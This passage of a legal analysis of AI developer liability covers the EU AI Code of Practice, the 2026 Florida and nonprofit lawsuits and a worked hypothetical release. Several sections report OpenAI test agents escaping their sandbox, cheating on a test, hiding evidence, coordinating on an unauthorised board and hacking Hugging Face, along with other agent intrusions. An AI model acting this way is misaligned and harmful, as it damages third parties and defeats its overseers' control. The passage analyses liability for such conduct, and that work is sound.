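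Competitors' models have a limited role under the Code. A company can study them when it gathers information about a risk. A company is exempt from the Code's security duties if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. It can also skip some work, including outside evaluation, if its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the Code came out. The company must also know the reference model in detail, which rules out most rivals' closed models.

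Unlike OpenAI's framework, the Code has no clause about lowering safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. But a company could still argue that little of the danger "stems from" its own model if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one, and the acceptance test doesn't clearly rule this out. The AI Office should reject the argument, because each company could make it about the other.

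### Companies that signed and companies that didn't

The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

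Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. But Samwald and colleagues warn that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could keep every commitment and still break the law.

Meta has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them. It gives up some legal certainty but avoids promising to follow the Code's acceptance test. In a dispute with Meta, the Commission would have to rely on the Act's vaguer duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's published text of the Act, the Commission can give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, but the Commission still describes this one as voluntary.

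### What the AI Office can do

Four articles of the AI Act set out the European Commission's main powers. *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* evaluations, *Article 93* corrective measures and *Article 101* fines.

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | To check whether the company complies with the Act |
| Evaluate the model, including through its source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
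| Request safeguards against a systemic risk | When an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one |
| Request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine the company | When it has broken the rules, or failed to comply with a request, intentionally or negligently |

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request safeguards against systemic risk, but the wording on recalls doesn't mention an evaluation. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before upholding a recall.

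The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion, whereas Illinois can fine a company at most $3 million for each repeated violation. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

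Developers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to Commission guidance that predates the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amendments. They include a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's online edition of the Act labels amended passages and shows none in the four articles on the Commission's powers.

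The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and use its formal powers when those aren't enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent these formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

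*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions to both companies about how many incidents had occurred, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission doesn't seem to have fined anyone or requested a recall so far.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research and development before a company places them on the market, and some lawyers think this exempts the incidents because they happened during testing. However, Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. One way to reconcile the two is to apply the duties to a model's development only if the company later places it on the market. The rules would then not cover a model that the company never marketed,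 even though it could break into other people's computers just as easily.

### How clearly companies define acceptable risk

The Code's test depends on companies writing down how much risk they will accept, and in 2025 few did this well. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score any of the twelve received on each criterion would have reached 54%.

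Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues thought could weaken standards across the industry.

The scores reflect which commitments a framework contains, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, and their criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. They also set a stricter standard than the Code, which accepts capability tiers where they want a stated probability. A low score for risk tolerance therefore doesn't prove that a company is breaking EU rules. The complaint about vague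 wording is more serious because the Code requires measurable tiers.

Since the study, Anthropic, Meta and Google revised their frameworks in 2026, and OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The study's overall scores for these companies are therefore out of date. Their scores for risk tolerance might not rise much, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI still don't state a maximum probability of catastrophe, and Meta's rule for Critical models doesn't define "acceptable".

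### Acceptable risk compared with recklessness

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, but a company that overlooks one of the four compulsory risks still breaks its commitments under the Code, because it promised to look for them. The AI Office can request safeguards or a recall before anyone is injured and without proving what the executives were thinking. The Commission has to prove fault only to impose a fine, and negligence is enough.

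However, under the Code the company writes the criteria for judging its own model, whereas a criminal defendant doesn't set the standard a jury applies. Suppose two companies have identical models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. One company accepts any risk below 1 in 100, and the other accepts nothing above 1 in 10,000. Only the first can release its model, although both models pose the same danger to the public. The test will give both the same result only if the AI Office is willing to tell the first company that its criteria are too lax.

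The Code requires companies to justify their criteria for acceptable risk and to keep their frameworks "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. A company therefore can't defend lax criteria by showing that its competitors' criteria are equally lax, though it might use that defence against a charge of recklessness.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to challenge companies in this way. When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for its safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. In November, an open letter that Uuk summarises complained that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

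The company's records could also end up in an American court. Under the Code, a company must keep its documentation of tests and safeguards for at least 10 years after a model goes on the market. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, but a claimant could ask an American judge to order the company to hand over its own copy. Those records might be evidence both that the company took care and that it knew about the risk.

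## The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI and other developers

American courts have said little about frontier AI, and none seems to have decided whether a developer was reckless to release a model. Two sets of cases from 2026 could bring them closer to deciding that question. Florida is suing OpenAI after a mass shooting, and four nonprofits are suing to stop five companies from building new models.

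### A shooting and a state lawsuit

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General's Office opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* dates the investigation to April 2026. The investigation was still open when the attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. OpenAI has denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT merely provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

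The *Complaint* from the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) alleges that ChatGPT told Ikner when the student union was busy, discussed how many victims would attract national coverage, and explained how his gun worked minutes before the attack. It also links ChatGPT to other killings and several suicides, in Florida and elsewhere.

Four of the ten counts allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive trade practices. The rest are negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of strict product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The gross negligence count comes closest to recklessness. It alleges that the defendants showed "conscious disregard or indifference" to life and safety, which is almost exactly the wording of Florida's punitive damages statute. But it also alleges that they were aware of the danger "or should have been aware", and "should have been aware" describes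 only negligence.

The trade practices counts require Florida to prove even less. Under the state's consumer statute, a violation is "willful" if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, and each willful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted a million of them as separate willful violations, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. A court may well count violations differently, but Florida can seek a very large penalty without proving recklessness.

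Benefits matter in several of the counts. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. One of the product claims also depends on whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Florida says they do, and it includes human extinction among the dangers, but it gives no probability of extinction and no estimate of what Floridians gain from ChatGPT. The jury in the California Pinto case, by contrast, had crash tests and the prices of the parts Ford had left out.

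Florida's best evidence about a release decision concerns GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, cut months of testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If Florida can prove this, it will have shown that OpenAI knew of an easy precaution and skipped it for a commercial reason. However, the complaint names five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", and Ikner isn't one of them. Florida would still have to connect the hurried testing to the shooting.

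### The request to stop new models

OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows* (2026) reported in July that Florida called the company's arguments for the move "frivolous". In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court without ruling on its merits. The judge held that the court lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rely on a breach of federal law, and that federal law had not completely displaced those claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

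On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. It would also restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language and its attempts to prolong conversations. In the motion, Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits and asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

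OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The state court doesn't seem to have ruled on the motion yet.

The motion relies heavily on break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including attempts on US government websites. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz note that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The June complaint was mainly about what ChatGPT tells people, but Florida is asking for an order against development. A judge could more easily grant the part about minors, which fits the original claims.

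Uthmeier also wants new laws with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He may doubt that existing criminal law is enough. Prosecuting OpenAI as an accomplice would require proof of intent, and nothing in the civil complaint suggests that OpenAI wanted anyone to be shot.

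### The breach of Hugging Face

The incident that appears in both sets of cases resulted from internal testing, not a release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents with reduced safeguards. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, recounts how the agents escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), reached the internet, and hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company. The agents were trying to cheat on the test and hide the evidence. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

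OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI over the break-in. It formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe thinks was commercially rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. If Hugging Face had sued, a court would have had to judge OpenAI's decision to run the tests, since OpenAI had not yet given anyone else access to the agents. That would have been simpler in some ways than judging a release, because there was no user's crime for OpenAI to blame and breaking into a server isn't speech.

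For later releases, the breach matters mostly as evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk. Before July, OpenAI might have argued that it had not expected hundreds of its agents to attack another company together, but it can't argue that about any model it has released since.

### Four nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They allege that the companies knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, 2026). They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The companies did not immediately comment.

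The suit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices and takes most of its standards from other laws. If a practice breaks one of those laws, the claimant usually doesn't also need to prove recklessness. The nonprofits say the developers endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. These allegations resemble California's definition of a nuisance, which covers things that are harmful to health or obstruct the free use of property.

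Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, including an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. It argues that developers don't understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them.

OpenAI's objection that Florida had singled out one company is weaker here, although developers outside the suit could carry on. Existing models would apparently stay on sale, so the public would lose only the improvements in newer ones. That loss could still be large if newer models would speed up medical research. The judge would need some way to compare it with a danger that nobody can measure well.

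### Executives' warnings as evidence

Both complaints quote the people who run the companies. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of the future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The nonprofits also quote Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

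These quotations make it very hard for the speakers to claim that they never considered catastrophe. The quotations are much weaker evidence about any particular release. Altman made his remark seven years before ChatGPT existed. Amodei's figure covers the whole future of AI, including what other companies and governments do, and "really, really badly" doesn't have to mean that people die.

If the 25% referred to a disaster, though, and came equally from 500 independent model releases, each release would carry a risk of about 1 in 1,700. That is well below a fixed 1% floor, but far above a floor that falls proportionally as the number of deaths rises. So even if Amodei's estimate is taken literally, whether the risk is "substantial" depends on which floor applies.

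Each quotation is also evidence mainly against the speaker's own company. Altman's opinion in 2015, for example, doesn't prove what Meta's executives believed in 2026. Treating general warnings as confessions would also discourage executives from warning about risks.

Florida's complaint also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company wrote that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". This is better evidence of awareness because it concerns a specific product and the kind of harm that Florida alleges.

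The nonprofits also cite Anthropic's registration statement for its initial public offering, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thought a catastrophe was. It better supports a request for an injunction, because it suggests that there might not be enough money to compensate victims afterwards.

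### Standing, duty and a user's crime

Judges have so far ruled mostly on preliminary questions.

| Case | Ruling | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (federal court in Florida) | May 2025: most claims could go ahead | Whether the company was liable, because the parties settled |
| *Brunell v. OpenAI* (Vermont) | March 2026: no emergency order | Whether someone with a stronger claim could get one |
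| Florida's suit against OpenAI | September 2026: back to state court | OpenAI's conduct and the request to stop new models |
| Private suits over the university shooting | Apparently none | Duty, causation and free speech |
| The nonprofits' suit | Apparently none | Everything, including standing |

Standing is the right to bring a case. Florida's attorney general has it by statute, but private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. They don't claim to own the computers that agents broke into.

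That may be enough to sue in California. In 2023 the state's supreme court let a medical association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time helping doctors respond to the insurer's policy. The time counted because the staff had not spent it on the lawsuit. A year later the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from doctors' groups that opposed an abortion drug, so the nonprofits would have found it harder to sue in federal court. Even in California, they would have to show that they diverted the resources because of these companies' unlawful conduct, which might be difficult for groups that campaign about AI anyway.

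The victims of the Florida shooting clearly have standing. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The victims' main problem is establishing that OpenAI owed them a duty. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

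This is a good answer to the complaint that OpenAI should have called the police, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. It is weaker against the complaint that OpenAI released a product that would help with an attack. Under the reasoning in *Hall*, a defendant does not have to know exactly who is in danger, and OpenAI could have known that some of its many users would plan violence without knowing which ones.

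*Garcia* helps the claimants on this point. A mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot and other defendants after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge, Anne Conway, accepted that releasing the chatbot could create a foreseeable risk and therefore a duty of care. She also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. But she had to assume the mother's allegations were true, and other trial judges don't have to follow her ruling.

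The Florida shooting also involves a user's deliberate crime against other people, whereas the victim in *Garcia* was the user. A criminal's free choice can break the chain of causation, but under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* it doesn't if the defendant's conduct was careless because that kind of crime was likely. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't avoid liability for a theft on the ground that the stranger chose to steal.

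The claimants must also show that ChatGPT made a difference. Instructions for a common handgun are easy to find, so OpenAI can argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The claimants might do better to rely on the conversations as a whole, because a chatbot, unlike a manual, can answer somebody's questions about publicity, timing and weapons over a long period and detect where they are leading. If the claimants can prove that a better-designed chatbot would have refused, and that the refusal would probably have delayed or discouraged the gunman, they have a credible case on causation.

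### Free speech

A widow who blames ChatGPT for her husband's death in the shooting has argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In *Garcia*, Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, so the case continued and the question remained open.

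If ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, OpenAI's claim that it only provided facts becomes much more important, because American law strongly protects the publication of true information. In 1997, however, a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it meant to help criminals, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

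A court order to test models more thoroughly raises fewer free speech problems than an order about what they may write. Florida's request to restrict first-person language is therefore especially vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because granting it would require a judge to decide how the chatbot may word its responses.

### Stopping a technology before it causes a disaster

Courts rarely stop a technology because it might cause a disaster. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two men who feared the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, holding that speculative fear was not an injury. The Vermont Superior Court likewise denied one man's emergency request to prevent OpenAI from altering its model, because he had shown neither standing nor irreparable harm (*Entry Regarding Motion*, 2026).

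The nonprofits have much better evidence than the collider's opponents had. Physicists thought the collider was safe, whereas AI developers themselves describe AI as possibly catastrophic, and their agents have already broken into other people's systems. Still, those break-ins mainly prove that more are likely, not that the next model will kill anybody. An order to stop all development would need a stronger justification than an order to seal the tests properly.

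Judges have been more willing to insist that a skipped step be completed. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld an order stopping an outdoor experiment with genetically engineered bacteria because the government had not properly assessed its environmental effects. The court didn't have to decide whether the experiment was too dangerous. Florida's demand for independent guardrails is closer to asking for a skipped step than the nonprofits' demand for a halt is. But the 1985 court was enforcing a statute that required an assessment, and no federal statute requires one before a company trains a frontier model.

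California judges can also decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would make them supervise complex economic policy. Deciding when five companies may resume building AI models might well count as supervising such policy.

### The case for prosecuting companies

Slabe argues that no existing crime fits the Hugging Face breach. A human who did what the AI agents did would have committed several offences, but an AI isn't a legal person. American law holds a corporation responsible for crimes its employees commit on the job for its benefit, and an AI isn't an employee either.

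If executives knowingly took a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death and someone died, a prosecutor could rely on the executives' state of mind rather than the model's. But federal computer crime law generally requires someone to access a computer intentionally. Nobody seems to have intended the break-in at Hugging Face, so even a reckless decision to run the tests would not have been enough to convict anyone under that law.

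Knowledge may also be split between teams at a company, with one aware of a model's abilities and another aware of a flaw in the sandbox. In a 1987 case about a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Courts have been much less willing to combine employees' states of mind to find a guilty intention, and it isn't clear that they would do so to find conscious disregard of a risk.

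Slabe describes a fix proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, which would treat an AI's conduct as that of the company that controls and benefits from it. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt, and proposes a new offence instead. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence would cover the Hugging Face breach. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

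The model for this is a British offence of failing to prevent fraud, but there are also American precedents. In 1943 and 1975 the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for company violations of food and drug law in which they had not taken part. But those offences carried fairly light penalties, and the Court usually expects proof of a guilty mind when the punishment is severe.

One objection to prosecution is that civil damages are enough, much as Epstein argued about the Pinto. But damages do nothing when the victim has a commercial reason not to sue, as Hugging Face had, and they deter too little when the company couldn't pay for the disaster. After a conviction, a court can also put the company on probation and supervise its safety programme. Regulators could do much of this without a criminal trial if legislatures gave them the power, but few have.

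The other objection is that a company should not be convicted when nobody in it had a guilty mind. Slabe concedes that the offence is really negligence with the burden of proof reversed, so a company could be guilty even if it had neither noticed the risk nor grossly departed from reasonable care. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a conviction expresses serious moral blame.

Slabe thinks a responsible developer would have little to worry about. This seems too optimistic, because the developer would have to persuade jurors who already knew its precautions had failed that those precautions had been reasonable. Requiring a gross failure of care would better protect careful developers and still let a court examine tests like the ones OpenAI ran in July.

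## An imagined release judged under each test

The pending lawsuits may settle before any court decides whether releasing a frontier model was reckless. An invented case lets us compare the tests on the same facts.

A company is about to release a model that is very useful in biology. It estimates a 1 in 500 chance each year that the model will materially help an attack that kills 1,000 people, which comes to 2 expected deaths a year. A second filter on the model's answers would halve the risk and cost $30 million a year. The company releases the model without the second filter.

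### Was the filter worth $30 million?

To apply the Hand formula, the company needs a value for the one expected death a year that the filter would prevent. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current figure of $14.2 million per life. The company would therefore spend $30 million to prevent $14.2 million of harm, and it could reasonably decline. It could not reasonably decline if the true chance of an attack is 1 in 100.

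| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths | Deaths the filter prevents | Value of preventing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2 | 1 | $14.2 million |
| About 1 in 237 | 4.2 | 2.1 | $30 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 5 | $71 million |

A fivefold error therefore reverses the result, and an error of slightly more than twofold would be enough. Errors of that size are easy to make. The company probably reached its figure by multiplying three guesses: how many people will attempt an attack, what share of them will get past the existing safeguards, and what share of those will succeed. If each guess is too low by a factor of about 1.7, the product is too low by a factor of five.

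The company should also account for its own doubts. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100, the weighted average of the two possibilities is about 1 in 278, and the filter is still slightly too expensive. At about 28%, the filter becomes worth buying. A company probably could not be sure that its doubt was closer to 20% than to 28%.

The calculation so far counts only deaths. If the attack would also do $16 billion of other damage, by injuring survivors and closing part of a city, the filter is barely worth buying even at 1 in 500.

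A jury might not do any of this arithmetic. Ramakrishnan quotes California's standard instruction on negligence, which tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Jurors would mostly encounter the formula through the lawyers and expert witnesses.

### The attack happens

Fourteen months after the release, an attacker kills 1,000 people, and investigators find that he used the model for months. The company's files contain its 1 in 500 estimate, with a note that the true figure could be five times higher. They also contain an email from a biosecurity researcher telling the chief executive that 1 in 100 was more realistic. The company had promised in its published safety framework to have outsiders test its safeguards, but skipped the test to keep its launch date. One competitor already used a similar filter.

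| Test | What the accuser must prove | The company's best answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, a gross deviation, and causation, all beyond reasonable doubt | The chief executive honestly believed the 1 in 500 estimate | Acquittal |
| Negligence | That a careful company would have acted differently, and that this would probably have prevented the deaths | The filter might not have stopped this attack | The company probably pays, after a hard fight over causation |
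| Strict liability | That the model caused the deaths | The attacker could have managed without it | The company pays |
| State disclosure law | That the company broke a duty in the statute, such as following its own framework | The framework allowed exceptions | A small fine |
| EU test | That the company failed in its duties to assess and reduce the risk, at least negligently | The risk met the company's own criteria | Probably a fine, and a request for safeguards |

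A prosecutor would first have to deal with the dispute over what "substantial" means. A 1 in 500 chance is below a fixed floor of 1%, but it is 200 times the minimum if the floor falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Proving that the risk was unjustifiable would be harder. If the model is worth $1 billion a year to its users, its benefits far exceed the $28 million value of two expected deaths, so releasing it in some form was easy to justify. The prosecutor would therefore have to concentrate on the missing filter and the skipped test.

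Leaving out the filter was defensible at the company's own estimate. The email and the note show that the chief executive knew the estimate might be badly wrong, but they don't show that she believed the higher figure. Even at 1 in 100, the filter was worth about 2.4 times its cost, so turning it down was a bad decision, but a jury could reasonably doubt that it was a gross deviation. A conviction would be realistic if she had instead replied that the risk was "probably 1 in 20" and ordered the launch anyway, because at that risk the filter would have been worth $355 million, nearly twelve times its cost.

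The families suing for negligence don't need to prove what she believed. A jury would probably find the company careless because of the researcher's email, the competitor's filter and the skipped test, especially since jurors judge in hindsight. But the families must also prove that the carelessness more likely than not caused the deaths, which means a probability above 50%. The filter would have halved the risk, so without further evidence there is only a 50% chance that it would have stopped this attack. To rely on the skipped test, the families would have to show that it would have exposed a weakness and that the company would have fixed it.

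Ramakrishnan expects courts to be fairly generous about this. When the usual rules on causation would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants, judges often relax them. For example, when a manufacturer fails to print a warning, many courts presume that the injured person would have heeded one. The families might also find better evidence. If the attacker's conversations with the model show that he gave up whenever the first filter blocked him, a second filter would probably have worked.

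They could also argue that the company should not have released the model at all. Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence law can apply to such a decision, but Ramakrishnan replies that it already does. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's legal argument is convincing, but it would not help much here because the model's benefits are so large.

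Strict liability makes most of these arguments irrelevant. At $10 million per death, the company owes $10 billion. Even so, the rule would not have led it to buy the filter. At a risk of 1 in 500, the filter lowers the company's expected damages by only $10 million a year, which is less than the filter costs.

Strict liability can also work worse than negligence when a company can't pay in full. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 100, the company knows this, and it has only $5 billion. Under strict liability, the filter would cut its expected payments from $50 million a year to $25 million, a saving smaller than the filter's $30 million cost, so the company wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, it would, because buying the filter would count as reasonable care and eliminate the full $50 million in expected payments. Ramakrishnan uses a similar example to defend negligence, though the argument depends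 on courts reliably recognising reasonable care after 1,000 people have died.

A state attorney general would have a simple case, because the state could rely on the skipped test without showing that it led to the attack. But under the Illinois law a first fine is at most $1 million, which comes to $1,000 for each death. If the company had never promised the test, skipping it might not have been a violation.

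If the company had signed the EU's code of practice, the AI Office would look at the company's acceptance criteria. Suppose the company had decided to accept any risk below 1 in 200. Its estimate of 1 in 500 passes, but the code also requires a safety margin. With a margin for the fivefold error the company had noted, the risk becomes 1 in 100 and fails. The company would then have to reduce the risk, for instance with the filter, even if the filter cost more than the value of the lives it was expected to save. On the same estimate, the Hand formula would not require a filter that cost that much.

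### Custom and the company's own promises

If no competitor had used such a filter, the company would say that it had followed normal practice. The leading American case on that defence is *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), in which the defence failed for the owner of two tugs without radios. The tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, each lost a coal barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast in March 1928.

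The tugs had passed a sheltered anchorage at the mouth of Delaware Bay the night before the storm. Other tugs, whose captains had heard the morning forecast, had already taken shelter there, according to the opinion reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*. The evening forecast was worse, and the captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have gone in too if he had received it.

Lawyers mostly remember Hand's remark that a whole industry may be too slow. Whitney's teaching notes, *Economics 319*, include a less famous part of the passage, in which Hand added that there was no real custom about radios because "some had them, some did not". So the court could side with the more careful captains without having to overrule an entire industry.

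The competitor's filter would play the same part in the imagined case. The families could point to a real company that thought the precaution necessary and could afford it. The defence would have to explain why the defendant's model was different, perhaps because it was less capable or had stronger safeguards elsewhere.

Courts have sometimes required a precaution that hardly anyone took. In 1974 Washington's highest court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although standard practice did not require the test. The later decisions that Go Syfert collects mostly treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. That seems right for AI, because a handful of companies could otherwise lower the legal standard by all omitting the same safeguard.

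Written standards can matter in the same way. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, already have potential legal force because a court can use them to decide what reasonable practice is. A company that had never endorsed the framework could still have to explain why it fell short.

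The company would find its own safety framework harder to explain away. It chose the outside test, told the public about it and then skipped it to meet a launch date. A jury could treat this as evidence that the company thought a careful developer would run the test. That evidence would not be conclusive, because a company may promise more than reasonable care requires.

Ramakrishnan suggests that public promises could also help create a legal duty. Governments obtained voluntary safety commitments from developers partly to protect potential victims, and probably held back from regulating because they relied on those commitments. His argument is mainly about models that commit fraud or theft, which cause financial losses that negligence law often doesn't cover. When people have been killed, courts need less persuading that the company owed them a duty, so the framework matters more as evidence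 of carelessness.

### Test reports and staff objections

The researcher's email is important because it went to the person who approved the release, gave a figure and arrived before the attack. General unease among staff would be much weaker evidence.

There seems to be plenty of it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

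The article would be of little use at a trial, since nobody can cross-examine an anonymous source. It also concerns models the companies had not released, and an executive who holds a model back because of such fears is hardly disregarding them. But lawyers could infer from it that there are probably emails and witnesses worth looking for. Both companies also replied to Mills, so neither could later claim to have been unaware of the concern. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

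Claimants already use staff objections in this way. Florida alleges that Altman overruled safety staff to launch GPT-4o sooner, and Ramakrishnan notes similar allegations in many private suits over suicides and killings. OpenAI responded to one of these suits, brought by the family of a teenager, Adam Raine, by saying that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. A jury would have to decide whether the tests were good enough to justify overruling the staff who objected.

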